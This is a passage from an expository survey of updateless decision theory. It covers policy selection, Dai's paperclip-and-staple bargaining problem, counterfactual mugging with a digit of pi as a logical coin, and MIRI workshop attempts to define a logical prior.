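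How strictly the agent avoids taking both boxes depends on how the predictor fills the closed box. Suppose the predictor fills it whenever it estimates at least a 95% chance that the agent will take only that box. The best policy is then to take only the closed box just over 95% of the time, which earns about $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to that estimate, the best policy is always to take only the closed box.

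Demski was less sure how policy selection would work in the prisoner's dilemma. He thought an agent might cooperate slightly more often than it expected the other player to. Two such agents would push each other toward full cooperation, but this isn't a stable equilibrium, because either could gain by cooperating slightly less often. He added that the result would probably be very different if the agents chose their policies at different times. Policy selection therefore doesn't settle what A and B would do.

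When Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how policy selection differed from UDT2, Demski said that he could define policy selection precisely but couldn't do so for UDT2. He didn't think it solved any problem that UDT2 would get wrong. Policy selection still allows waiting, since one possible policy is to think longer before making the real choice.

### How early is early enough?

Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick" because it depends on a careful choice of *f*. The agent has to choose its policy after its beliefs are reasonably sensible but before it learns anything it would be better off ignoring. He had no principled way to find that point.

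In some problems, policy selection gives the right answer only if the agent chooses a policy before it has worked out that it exists. Suppose someone examines an agent's code and runs the agent only if they can predict that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Once it knows it exists, it has no further reason to plant them.

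Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for problems of this kind at the beginning and deciding what to do as soon as one appeared. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough for it to recognize them. Alignment researcher Richard Ngo later suggested adding another stage, in which the agent uses its beliefs from day *f*(*f*(*n*)) to choose how to use those from day *f*(*n*). In the example above, the agent would make this first choice on about the third day.

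Martín Soto, who had worked on the same problem, replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but the earliest stage is also more likely to make silly decisions. He thought no general solution could exist, because to know in advance which facts to ignore, an agent must either have thought about them already or have been lucky in its prior. Soto's point doesn't rule out a choice of *f* that works well in the world an agent lives in, and he agreed with Demski that the human prior was a better place to look than a general theorem. Demski worried that an AI that ignores too much may hand control to beings that we don't think exist, and that one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate.

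Choosing *f* well would still not solve every problem. In one called Troll Bridge, an agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge. But a troll will blow up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if it crosses as part of a random experiment. The agent should therefore cross whenever it isn't experimenting. Demski sketched an argument that policy selection eventually stops it from doing so:

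1. Suppose the agent can prove, by the time it chooses its policy, that crossing leads to 0.
2. It will then never choose to cross as its best option, so if it does cross, it must be experimenting.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to 0.
4. The agent can therefore prove that if "crossing leads to 0" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.

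The agent concludes that crossing leads to 0 and stays where it is. A more slowly growing *f* only delays this, because the agent will eventually have time to find the proof. Demski hadn't checked the argument in detail. Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the money in the inductor's market strongly favored crossing. Demski expected that trader to lose its money as soon as the inductor began proving that crossing was bad, at least if the inductor's probability for a statement jumps to 100% once it has a proof.

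Diffractor's *UDT1.01* series tries another way of using an earlier self's judgment. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* starts from the fact that the earlier self can't have considered every situation in advance, so the later agent can't simply look up its beliefs in a finished list. The later agent has to be able to ask the earlier self about situations it never considered, and the earlier self has to be able to think further before it gives a sensible answer. Someone still has to decide how much further thinking to allow, because with too much, the answer can reflect facts the agent was supposed to ignore.

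## Paperclips, staples and a digit of pi

In the prisoner's dilemma with unequal thinking time, B would have done better to commit itself before working out A's move. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* describes two agents who would both want to commit before working out a digit of pi. Once they know the digit, one of them controls everything and the other has nothing to trade. Dai didn't know what they should do. He still included the interaction between bargaining and logical uncertainty in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), a list of problems he had tried to make clearer to himself and others.

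### The offer

A paperclip maximizer wants as many paperclips as possible and nothing else. In Dai's case, one wakes up and Omega tells it that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Omega used the digit to decide who would control the universe and what the universe could produce.

| Millionth digit of pi | Who gets control | What the universe can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | The paperclip maximizer | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples |
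| Even | A staple maximizer | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples |

The paperclip maximizer computes the digit for itself and gets the same answer. A staple maximizer then asks it to hand over control. The staple maximizer argues that before they knew the digit, they would both have wanted to agree that whoever got control would give it to the other.

Whichever agent is in control can either make ten billion of the things it wants or let the other agent make ten billion times as many of the things that other agent wants. Counted in paperclips alone, the exchange is as follows:

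| What the paperclip maximizer knows | If both agents would keep control | If both agents would hand it over |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the digit | ½ × 10¹⁰ | ½ × 10²⁰ |
| The digit is odd | 10¹⁰ | 0 |

One commenter asked how an agent that values only paperclips could conclude that the staple maximizer should be in charge. The agent couldn't conclude this from the second row. The staple maximizer's argument relies entirely on the first row, and it doesn't require the agent to care about staples or compare their value with that of paperclips.

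If Omega had tossed a coin instead, this would be similar to counterfactual mugging, but with two players. A UDT1 agent would still give the other result of the toss a weight of one half, and it would hand over control if it expected the staple maximizer to do the same in its place. With a digit of pi, a single world program computes the digit and acts on the result, and no correct run of that program could produce an even digit.

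### Dai's verdict on his own theories

In the discussion under his post, Dai added an earlier stage, in which Omega explains the arrangement before the paperclip maximizer can compute the digit, and doesn't reveal it. Omega then offers to replace the maximizer with an AI that will hand over control. Accepting seems right, since it gives the maximizer a 50% chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of a 50% chance of 10¹⁰.

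Dai concluded that UDT1 would accept the offer and rewrite itself, while UDT2 would hand over control without having to do so. If something is wrong with the deal, both theories are wrong. He asked what the right theory would then be, and how it could justify refusing Omega's offer.

He didn't write out the calculations behind this verdict. The ones below are a reconstruction based on what each version chooses and when it uses its mathematical intuition module, M.

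When Omega makes a UDT1 agent this offer, M can't yet compute the digit, so it assigns probability ½ to histories in which the digit is even. If the staple maximizer would hand over control in those histories, accepting is worth ½ × 10²⁰ paperclips. M can predict that the agent will keep control later if it declines, but that is worth only ½ × 10¹⁰ paperclips, so the agent accepts.

If Omega never makes the offer, the agent's only decision comes after M has had time to compute the digit. M then assigns zero probability to every history in which the digit is even, whatever the agent outputs. This makes handing over control worth nothing and keeping it worth 10¹⁰, so UDT1 keeps it. The agent hasn't updated on Omega's announcement, which is only part of its input, but M has computed the same fact independently. A UDT1 agent therefore wants to be rewritten because it expects that M will have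 computed more by the time the agent has to decide.

UDT1.1 does no better if it chooses its policy this late. An agent could do the calculation in McAllister's formula before M found the digit and store the result. It would then hand over control when the time came. But the formula doesn't specify when to do the calculation.

*“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* describes a UDT2 agent as interrupting M from time to time and choosing a program to become. Suppose the agent does this once before M has found the digit, and M will have found it by the next interruption. The agent's main options are as follows.

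| Program | Value before M finds the digit |
|---|---|
| Hand over control if I have it | ½ × 10²⁰ |
| Keep control if I have it | ½ × 10¹⁰ |
| Let M run and choose again later | ½ × 10¹⁰ |

Waiting is worth no more than keeping control, because the agent will know the digit by the next interruption and will then choose to keep control. The agent therefore becomes the first program at once and sticks to it after computing the digit. It doesn't need Omega's offer, since every decision in UDT2 is already a choice of program.

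This reconstruction depends on when the first interruption comes. If it came after M had found the digit, UDT2 would compare 0 with 10¹⁰ and keep control, just like UDT1. In Dai's original story, the agent has already checked the digit when the staple maximizer speaks to it, so his verdict on UDT2 seems to assume that the agent chose its program before the check.

### What the staple maximizer would have done

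These calculations assume that the staple maximizer would hand over control of the universe if the digit were even. Nesov pointed out that this makes the case a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the amounts each agent can expect before either knows the digit.

| | Staple maximizer would hand over | Staple maximizer would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer would hand over | 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips, 5 × 10¹⁹ staples | No paperclips, 5 × 10¹⁹ + 5 × 10⁹ staples |
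| Paperclip maximizer would keep | 5 × 10¹⁹ + 5 × 10⁹ paperclips, no staples | 5 × 10⁹ paperclips, 5 × 10⁹ staples |

Each agent does better by keeping control, whatever the other would do, but both do far better if both would hand it over than if both would keep it. Using a coin instead of the digit would remove the puzzle about mathematical knowledge but not this dilemma. The one-player version, counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, roughly replaces the staple maximizer with a reliable machine, which removes the dilemma but keeps the puzzle.

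Let *a* be the probability that the staple maximizer would hand over control if the paperclip maximizer would, and *b* the probability that it would do so if the paperclip maximizer would not. Before anyone knows the digit, handing over control is worth

½ × 10²⁰ × *a*,

and keeping it is worth

½ × 10¹⁰ + ½ × 10²⁰ × *b*.

Handing over control is better if *a* − *b* is more than 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The paperclip maximizer therefore needs only a very slight reason to think that the other agent's choice depends on its own, but it does need one. If the staple maximizer would hand over control no matter what, *a* and *b* are both 1, and the paperclip maximizer should keep any control it gets.

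The threshold is so low because the agent values every paperclip equally. One commenter noticed that they intuitively valued paperclips this way when imagining parallel worlds, but roughly logarithmically when the uncertainty was about mathematics. If, on a logarithmic scale, having no paperclips is worth 0, having 10¹⁰ is worth 10 and having 10²⁰ is worth 20, then handing over control is worth 10*a* and keeping it is worth 5 + 10*b*, so *a* − *b* has to be more than one half. The exchange is still worthwhile, but only if the partner's behavior is fairly closely tied to the agent's own.

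The staple maximizer's speech is no evidence of such a tie, because in an odd universe it has nothing to lose by asking and would ask even if it would have refused the same request in an even one. Commenters mostly assumed that the two agents use the same decision procedure, and one said there is no point in trading with an unknown algorithm.

Another commenter argued that if the agents share a decision procedure, the paperclip maximizer should hand over control without being asked, as soon as it discovers that the universe can produce more staples than paperclips. This would apply whether it learned the fact from Omega or from cosmology. The commenter found the conclusion hard to accept, and attributed this to intuitions formed among humans, who can't know that somebody else shares their decision procedure.

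But a shared procedure may not be enough. Suppose the agents run the same program, except for the line that specifies what to maximize. Swapping "paperclip" with "staple" and "odd" with "even" turns each agent's situation into the other's. Until the program computes the digit, it should reach matching conclusions for both agents. Once it has computed the digit, the two situations no longer match, because one is real and the other is mathematically impossible. The paperclip maximizer, knowing that the digit is odd, then has to infer from its own choice what the staple maximizer would do if it had found the digit to be even.

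Commenters on Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), a follow-up to Dai's post, pointed out that it is unclear what it means to ask how an agent would act after checking the digit and finding it even, since an agent that checked correctly would find it odd. The one-player version can't be stated without settling this question, because Omega's payment depends on the answer. Dai replied that his own problem can be stated without settling it, because what the staple maximizer would do in the impossible world is part of the solution. He is right, but the paperclip maximizer still needs an answer to estimate *a* − *b*.

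A UDT2 agent might have another way to make sure its partner keeps the deal, though Dai didn't work it out for this case. Each agent could become a program that hands over control only if both agents have become that program within some time limit, like K in the prisoner's dilemma. If the staple maximizer became anything else, the paperclip maximizer would keep an odd universe and its 10¹⁰ paperclips. But both agents would have to choose before learning the digit. A staple maximizer with a much faster M might know the digit from the start, and would then keep an even universe instead of handing it over.

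The agents could also disagree about the terms. Nesov observed that they might agree to hand over control only with certain probabilities, and that each would most like the other to hand over control while it keeps its own. Suppose the staple maximizer would always hand over control and the paperclip maximizer would do so with probability *x*. The staple maximizer then expects ½ × 10²⁰ × *x* staples. Without a deal it expects ½ × 10¹⁰, so both agents gain from a deal with any *x* above 10⁻¹⁰.

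With Dai's numbers, the two maximizers would have little to bargain over. Lowering *x* from 1 to almost nothing would gain the paperclip maximizer about five billion paperclips, on top of fifty billion billion, while the staple maximizer would lose nearly everything. But suppose the larger amounts were only three times the smaller ones. Then any *x* between 1/3 and 1 would be better for both than no deal, and they could know that they should make a deal without knowing which one. At the low end of that range, the paperclip maximizer would expect 22% more paperclips than from a full exchange, and the staple maximizer two-thirds fewer staples.

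### How much should an agent set aside?

Dai presents his case as a dilemma. If the staple maximizer is right, agents should apparently honor deals they would have made if they hadn't known facts they now know. Dai then asks what deal the paperclip maximizer would have made if it hadn't known the first digit of pi, or that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staple maximizer is wrong, he asks whether this means the agents shouldn't agree to the exchange even before they know the digit.

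Refusing the exchange before knowing the digit is hard to defend. If the other agent will reciprocate, the exchange is a bet that loses 10¹⁰ paperclips if the digit is odd and wins 10²⁰ if it is even. Anyone who assigns probabilities to unknown digits should take it.

Alternatively, one could say that agents should make a deal while they don't know the digit, and hand over control later only if they made one. Some people favor a similar rule, under which an agent disregards what it observes but not what it computes. An agent following this rule never has a reason to avoid thinking about the digit when it faces the decision. If it expects a case like Dai's, it can bind itself or build a successor beforehand.

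This position is reasonable and matches what UDT1 does, but it brings back precommitment and its usual drawbacks. In Dai's original story, the agent wakes up to find that Omega has already done everything, so it would be too late to precommit. UDT was supposed to work even for agents that had no chance to precommit in time.

The other answer, honoring the deal, needs a limit. Suppose Omega had used, instead of the digit, a fact that the agent once thought had a probability *q* of being false. By that old estimate, exchanging control is worth *q* × 10²⁰ paperclips and keeping it is worth (1 − *q*) × 10¹⁰. The exchange is better if *q* is more than about one in ten billion. An agent that once saw a one-in-a-million chance that pi began with an even digit would have valued the exchange at 10¹⁴ paperclips, compared with about 10¹⁰ for keeping control. With stakes like these, the agent would have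 to honor deals about nearly everything it had ever been slightly unsure of.

A commenter on Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) had already raised a similar question by replacing the digit of pi with ever more obvious facts. There seems to be a natural limit to how obvious the fact can be. An agent that didn't know that 1 + 1 = 2 couldn't work out that half of 10²⁰ is more than half of 10¹⁰, so it is unclear what deal it would have made. In the discussion under Slepnev's follow-up, one commenter suggested that a logical coin has to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agents themselves. If it is easier, even a causal agent would have known the answer before it could commit, and would never have agreed.

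This still doesn't settle which facts between 1 + 1 = 2 and the millionth digit of pi an agent should set aside. It could set aside only the facts it was once ignorant of, but then its choice would depend on accidents of how it was built. If one paperclip maximizer came with a table of a million digits and another had to compute them, the first would keep control and the second would hand it over, although they now know the same things. The staple maximizer's history would matter too, because one that had never been ignorant of the digit wouldn't have made the deal.

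Another suggestion in the thread under Dai's post was to decide which deals the AI should honor by what its programmers knew when they wrote it. If they knew the first digit of pi but not the millionth, the AI should honor deals about the millionth digit but not about the first. Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) develops this idea into a "logical prior" that an agent inherits from its creators.

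That is good advice for the programmers, who would want their AI to take the deal. The AI itself has less reason to hand over control once it knows that doing so will produce no paperclips. One commenter thought that an AI that found itself refusing might even see this as good news, because its designers had been luckier than they deserved, but still thought the AI should change itself to act more as UDT recommends in the future.

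### Nesov changes his mind

Nesov's first answer was that the paperclip maximizer should keep everything. He applied his method for counterfactual mugging, which has agents coordinate using only the knowledge they share. Both players can compute the digit, so they don't have to ignore it as they would a coin toss. They can plan together for a universe where the digit is odd and the staple maximizer has nothing to offer.

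The method gives a clear limit, since the agents set aside only what they don't share. One commenter objected that about half of all such digits are even, so an agent that expects to meet various Omegas should hand over control. The commenter admitted that bringing in other Omegas was cheating, and Nesov agreed. He argued that an agent that keeps control gets everything available in each particular case, and that dividing what is available across all possible cases is a different problem. He would hand over control only to the extent that one can't isolate this case from others like it.

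Another commenter made the same issue concrete by asking how Omega had chosen the digit. Suppose it used a quantum coin to pick one of the first 84 digits of pi. Counting the 3 at the start, exactly 42 of them are odd. An agent that knew all 84 by heart should then still hand over control, because Omega might have picked an even one. Across all 84 choices, the two agents would make 42 × 10¹⁰ paperclips if both kept control and 42 × 10²⁰ if both handed it over. Nesov's agent makes all the paperclips it can in the cases where it has control, but it gets none in the others, where ten billion times as many could be made.

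This is ordinary updatelessness about a random event, and UDT1 can handle it. It doesn't help if Omega was always going to use the millionth digit. It also doesn't help if Omega searched for a round number whose digit was odd, unless Omega was just as likely to search for an even one.

Dai replied to Nesov with the story in which Omega offers to replace the agent before it can compute the digit. Nesov first asked whether the agent would have enough computing power later. If so, he didn't see what it could gain by modifying itself now, since it could work out any decision when the time came. He made exceptions for an agent that might have less computing power later, or that might need to show its commitment to players who couldn't follow its more complicated reasoning.

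Neither exception applies to Dai's agent. It will have more computing power later, which will stop it from handing over control. An agent using Nesov's method would therefore want to abandon that method before learning the digit. After this exchange, Nesov wrote that Dai had convinced him he was confused.

To explain the confusion, he called the agent in control the winner and the other the loser. Before they know which is which, each can expect 5 × 10¹⁹ of what it wants if they agree to exchange control. Once they know, the winner can choose only between 0 and 10¹⁰, and the loser can't bargain for anything. If the winner keeps control, each agent's expected gain falls to 5 × 10⁹. Learning the digit appears to leave both agents worse off, whether the digit is odd or even.

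That would be odd for an agent on its own, which on average never does worse by learning something for free, since it can always ignore what it learned. Nesov compared the case to Agent Simulates Predictor, where an agent also does badly because it takes too much into account. Dai had already noticed the similarity, but thought the right choice was clearer in that problem. One likely reason is that an agent that takes only the closed box there actually receives a million dollars, while the paperclip maximizer that hands over control receives nothing in the only universe that exists.

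Nesov then suggested that the decision might involve four agents.

| Digit | Winner | Loser | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip maximizer | Staple maximizer | Yes |
| Even | Staple maximizer | Paperclip maximizer | No |

By the same method, the four would set aside their knowledge of the digit and of who had won, and their joint strategy would presumably have the winner hand over control. The paperclip maximizer in the odd universe would give up its 10¹⁰ paperclips, and in return its impossible counterpart would get 10²⁰.

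The members of the second pair have what Nesov called the "bizarre property" of knowing that they are impossible. He thought they could still reason, and compared them to a theory that combines the usual axioms of arithmetic with a statement that those axioms are inconsistent. If the usual axioms are consistent, this theory is consistent too. But a finite calculation can refute a wrong value for the millionth digit of pi. The impossible agents can reason sensibly only if they never complete that calculation, or if something keeps its result from affecting the rest of their mathematics.

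The proposal recovers the 10²⁰ by adding the right agents to the group. But one could just as well add a pair for whom pi begins with an even digit, or a pair for whom 1 + 1 = 3. All six or eight agents would then have to set those facts aside too, so the proposal still needs the limit that Dai was asking for.

It is also hard to say why the real agent should care what its impossible counterpart gets. With a coin, one can at least believe that the other result happened somewhere. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) noted that ordinary updatelessness fits well with modal realism, the view that all possible worlds are real, but that it is unclear what view of reality would support the same attitude toward mathematical facts. A commenter on Dai's post treated the problem as a question of what the agent values. In this view, the agent can hand over control if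 it gives worlds with different arithmetic about as much weight as its own and expects the staple maximizer there to reciprocate. If it gives those worlds no weight, it should keep control. The commenter added that this line of thought felt "silly and wrong".

Nesov later decided that his first view had been right. Only the loser can receive the 10²⁰, and only from a winner who doesn't yet know that it has won. Learning the digit makes the winner stronger and the loser weaker, so he no longer saw anything wrong with the prize disappearing. On this view, the lost value is no more mysterious than in ordinary insurance. Two farmers might agree in spring to share their harvests, but after a hailstorm has destroyed one farm, the other farmer has nothing to gain by agreeing.

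The comparison explains why knowledge can destroy value, but not what the farmer with the good harvest should do if the two had made no agreement in spring. Nesov soon added a line to his comment saying that he had changed his mind back.

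## Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin

Without the staple maximizer, Dai's problem is whether an agent should set aside a mathematical fact the way a UDT agent sets aside the result of a coin toss. In the one-player version, Omega computes the millionth digit of pi. If the digit is odd, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is even, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been odd. The agent has time to compute the digit before it answers.

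In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev contrasted the designer's view of this problem with the algorithm's. A designer who thinks the digit is equally likely to be even or odd would want to write an algorithm that pays, even when the algorithm has a proof that the digit is odd. To an algorithm with that proof, this is like Omega demanding $100 because 2 + 2 = 4.

### Slepnev's argument for paying

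Slepnev first put his case for paying to Dai in a chat, and then posted it under *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. It has six steps:

1. A good decision theory always does what it would have precommitted to doing.
2. Precommitting amounts to writing a successor AI.
3. Suppose an AI that can't yet compute the digit writes a program, P, that will face the mugging. P will have all the computing power it needs, and the AI receives whatever P wins or loses.
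4. Writing P comes down to supplying one bit, which is whether P pays when Omega asks.
5. Choosing "pay" is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd.
6. An AI that bets on digits of pi will accept. It should therefore also pay in the mugging, even if it can already compute the digit.

At even odds, the bet in step 5 is worth $4,950, as in the version with a coin.

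Nesov objected to step 4 because P will be able to compute the digit, so the AI could give it a rule that depends on the digit, just as a rule could depend on an observation. Slepnev briefly thought this refuted his argument, then decided it didn't. McAllister had pointed out that Omega asks for money only if the digit is odd, so P can infer from the request that the digit is odd. A program that pays only if the digit is even would refuse every request it could receive, so the AI does have just one bit to choose.

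Nesov accepted this but thought the bit should be "refuse". He argued that an agent who sees a coin toss learns which of its possible worlds it is in, and the world where the coin landed the other way still exists and matters as much as before, whereas an agent who computes a digit of pi learns which worlds exist at all. If the digit is odd, there is no world where it is even, and so no $10,000 reward to justify paying. Nesov added that this is a new kind of problem for UDT, which assumes a fixed collection of worlds and uses observations only to locate the agent among them. Here, when the agent finds itself on one branch of a policy, it changes its estimate of what the other branches are worth.

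This describes P's position accurately, but the AI writing P is in a different position. The AI assigns an expected value of $4,950 to a program that pays and $0 to one that refuses. Once Omega has asked, P assigns a value of −$100 to paying. Both calculations are right given what each knows, and the AI would spend up to $4,950 to keep P from following Nesov's advice. Anyone who agrees with Nesov therefore has to give up step 1.

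Step 1 is open to doubt. A commenter on Slepnev's follow-up asked whether anyone had proved that an agent never loses by doing what it would have precommitted to do. Another replied that no proof could cover every case, because agents might be punished for precommitting in some universes. Nesov thought the wording was dangerous because it left out the extra facts that agents can use when they coordinate in the present.

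A designer who doesn't know the digit doesn't need step 1, because steps 2 to 5 already show which program to write. Step 1 is needed only to persuade an agent that already knows the digit, and critics of UDT reject the same move in the visible bomb case. One participant in the discussion made a similar distinction, saying that Slepnev was very likely right about what kind of AI to write, but that Dai was asking the harder question of which decision theory to follow oneself.

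Slepnev saw another possible response at step 6, which is that the argument may show only that it is odd to represent mathematical uncertainty with probabilities. But an agent without such probabilities would have no basis for accepting even a bet of $100 against $10,000 on a digit it had no time to compute.

### What Omega has to imagine

In step 5, Omega has to work out what P would do if a digit that is really even were odd. Commenters had raised this difficulty about the one-player version.

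A reply under Slepnev's follow-up proposed that Omega compare the lengths of proofs. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a false one, so if the digit is even, Omega can prove both "if the digit is odd, P pays" and "if the digit is odd, P refuses". Under the proposal, Omega should go by the shorter proof. If P's code makes it pay whenever Omega asks, Omega can prove the first statement in a few lines from the code. To prove the second, Omega would have to calculate the digit, show that it is even and use the contradiction with the assumption that it is odd, which takes far longer.

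The rule could fail if the digit had an unusually short proof, because the agent might then lose the $10,000 through no fault of its own. One answer is that a digit so easy to prove can't serve as a logical coin.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* raises a more general difficulty. Its agent, a kind of logical inductor, can estimate the digit by many methods at once, including well-known algorithms, random sampling and encrypted calculations. To make every method give the wrong digit, Omega would have to falsify other facts connected with the digit, then facts connected with those, and eventually all of mathematics. If Omega alters only the calculations it recognizes, its prediction will depend on how the agent happens to compute the digit.

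Suppose two agents both know that the digit is even. Each follows the rule of paying Omega if it believes the digit is even and refusing if it believes the digit is odd. When Omega imagines an odd digit, it alters the second agent's calculations but not the first's. In the imagined situation, the first agent therefore still believes the digit is even and pays, while the second believes it is odd and refuses. Omega then gives $10,000 to the first and nothing to the second, although they follow the same rule and would behave identically in reality. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair because Omega rewards how an agent thinks rather than what it does.

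This weakens Slepnev's argument less than it might seem to. A program that pays whenever Omega asks never uses the digit, so it earns the $4,950 however Omega alters calculations. The uncertainty concerns programs that compute the digit first. One that pays only if it finds the digit even is worth $5,000 if Omega leaves its calculation unaltered, and nothing if Omega alters it.

On this view, an agent should learn everything that stays the same in the situation Omega imagines, and choose its policy only then. Suppose Omega uses a random bit, asking for $1 if the bit is 0 and paying $2 if it is 1 and the agent would have paid. A second bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, serves as a clue, because it matches Omega's bit 75% of the time. An agent that ignores the clue and always pays can expect 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50. An agent that looks at the clue, and pays only if it is 1, can expect

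0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = $0.625.

Looking at the clue helps as long as Omega keeps the clue fixed when it imagines its own bit coming out differently. If Omega would change the clue too, the agent should choose its policy before looking. This is a definite test for which information to set aside, but the agent can apply it only if it knows how Omega makes predictions.

### Freezing one's ignorance

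Slepnev tentatively concluded that a UDT agent needs a "logical prior", a set of weights on mathematical possibilities that its creator builds in at the start. The agent would keep using these weights to judge its policies whatever it later proved, which would make it logically updateless. The logical prior would play the same role for mathematics that UDT's ordinary prior plays for physical worlds.

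The creator has to fix its state of ignorance as of a particular moment, and the choice of moment is arbitrary. A commenter suggested that two UDT agents might fail to coordinate only because their weights were set at different times.

The agent would also have to keep making sacrifices for worlds it can prove impossible. Slepnev found it startling that an agent might accept bargains to help its copies in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. Nesov called caring about mathematical statements a "type error", because an agent can care about physical worlds or abstract structures, but statements only describe them. He thought there might be a prior over the structures themselves, but that it would not be a prior over statements.

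Counterfactual reasoning about the digit also faces a technical obstacle, because contradictory axioms imply every statement. An agent that took a false claim about the digit as an axiom could prove both that paying Omega earns $10,000 and that it earns nothing.

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) gives another reason why logical updatelessness is harder than the ordinary kind. In simple models of UDT, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only by observing the world, so it can choose a complete policy at the beginning for its later selves to follow. An agent that also learns mathematics becomes more capable as it learns. Its early self can't list a response to every theorem it might prove, so it has to choose a complicated program and hand control to a later self whose reasoning it doesn't understand. The essay compares this to a human trying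 to direct a more powerful AI.

### Three attempts at a logical prior

In September 2013, Slepnev brought the problem to a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. His *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describe a series of ideas, most of them his own or Christiano's, for designing an agent that would pay in the mugging but would still calculate the digit if offered an ordinary bet on it.

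The first attempt started from a method that Benja Fallenstein and Christiano had devised for assigning probabilities to consistent mathematical theories. The method begins with an empty theory and goes through every possible axiom in turn. If the theory already proves or disproves an axiom, nothing changes. Otherwise, either the axiom or its negation is added at random. Every consistent theory with finitely many axioms has some chance of being the result.

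This doesn't help with the mugging, because a theory with the wrong digit of pi is inconsistent and gets no weight. The workshop therefore tried requiring only "local consistency", meaning that a theory has no short proof of a contradiction. But then the method can reach a point where it can add neither an axiom nor its negation. Suppose "short" means under 1,000 lines, and that adding either one leads to a contradiction in 900 lines. Combining the two proofs shows that the original theory was already inconsistent, but the combined proof is about 1,800 lines long, so the theory passes the test even though neither extension does. The participants considered adjusting the earlier probabilities whenever this happened, but they couldn't guarantee that the probabilities would ever converge.

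The second attempt defined the "quality" of a theory as the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement. A fully consistent theory has quality 1, but an inconsistent one can still have a quality close to 1. The quality of a statement is that of the highest-quality theory containing it. Omega could then treat "if A were true, B would be true" as correct whenever "A and B" has the same quality as A alone.

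The definition counts too many counterfactuals as true. Peano arithmetic (PA) can neither prove nor disprove its own consistency. Adding either the statement that PA is consistent or its negation to PA gives a consistent theory of quality 1. The definition therefore implies both that if PA were true, PA would be consistent, and that if PA were true, PA would be inconsistent. An Omega that used this definition might likewise conclude that an agent both would and wouldn't have paid.

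The participants then considered the lengths of proofs, as Slepnev had done for Omega in an earlier discussion. Let A() be the agent's output and U() the resulting utility. If the agent doesn't choose output *a*, one can prove anything about what would follow from "A() = *a*". Some of these proofs are natural and trace the effects the output would have in the world. Spurious proofs first simulate the agent, show that it doesn't choose *a*, and derive an absurdity from that. The natural proofs should usually be shorter.

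Suppose several incompatible results, such as U() = 1 and U() = 2, have proofs of lengths *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on, and let *P*(*L*) be a weight that shrinks as proofs get longer. The probability of the first result is then

*P*(*L*₁) / (*P*(*L*₁) + *P*(*L*₂) + …).

If each extra symbol halves the weight, a result with a proof of 1,000 symbols has 1,024 times the weight of one with a proof of 1,010 symbols, and gets a probability of about 99.9%. Dividing by the total matters because in a complicated problem all the proofs may be long and so have tiny weights.

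To turn this into a proper probability distribution, one can imagine generating random proofs in PA, with shorter ones more likely, and discarding the invalid ones. Each remaining proof of "X implies Y" is an arrow from X to Y. The probability that the agent will get utility *u* if it outputs *a* is the share of arrows from "A() = *a*" to statements about U() that end at "U() = *u*". These probabilities add up to 1 for each output. The true utility gets probability 1 for the output the agent actually gives.

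In the third attempt, which Slepnev labeled successful, the workshop applied this method to inconsistent theories as well. One theory might be PA plus the statement that the digit is even, and another PA plus the statement that it is odd. The inconsistent one can prove everything, but reaching a contradiction in it takes a long calculation, so short proofs about the mugging should mostly determine the probabilities it gives. The agent averages its probabilities over the theories, using weights that serve as its logical prior. It can estimate the result to any precision from finitely many proofs.

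An agent that chose its output this way would still mishandle an ordinary bet. Giving each theory equal weight, it would accept a bet on the digit without bothering to calculate it. Slepnev therefore borrowed from UDT2 the idea of choosing a program to run. The agent looks for the program B with the highest expected utility,

Σ *u* × P(U() = *u* | A runs B), summed over every possible utility *u*,

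then runs B and returns its output. He called this algorithm UDT1.5, so as not to use up a whole version number on something that might turn out to be wrong.

The comparison of the main programs below assumes equal weight on the two theories and an Omega that can make B find an odd digit in the situation it imagines. The ordinary bet has the same stakes as the mugging.

| Program | Value in the mugging | Value in the ordinary bet |
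|---|---|---|
| Agree without computing the digit | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Refuse without computing the digit | $0 | $0 |
| Compute the digit and agree only if it is even | $0 | $5,000 |

An agent that uses the same frozen weights in both cases will ignore the digit in the mugging and calculate it for the bet. Logical updatelessness therefore allows an agent to do mathematics, as long as it uses its original weights to choose how to act on the results.

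UDT1.5 defines a logical prior mathematically, but Slepnev claims only that it works "given a suitable prior". Someone still has to choose the mathematical theories and their weights, so the algorithm doesn't determine whose logical uncertainty to hold fixed. The algorithm also depends on natural proofs being shorter than spurious ones, which the notes make plausible but don't prove. Slepnev wasn't sure whether the right theory would keep separate weights for physical worlds and mathematical theories or use a single kind of uncertainty for both.

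### Revising the prior

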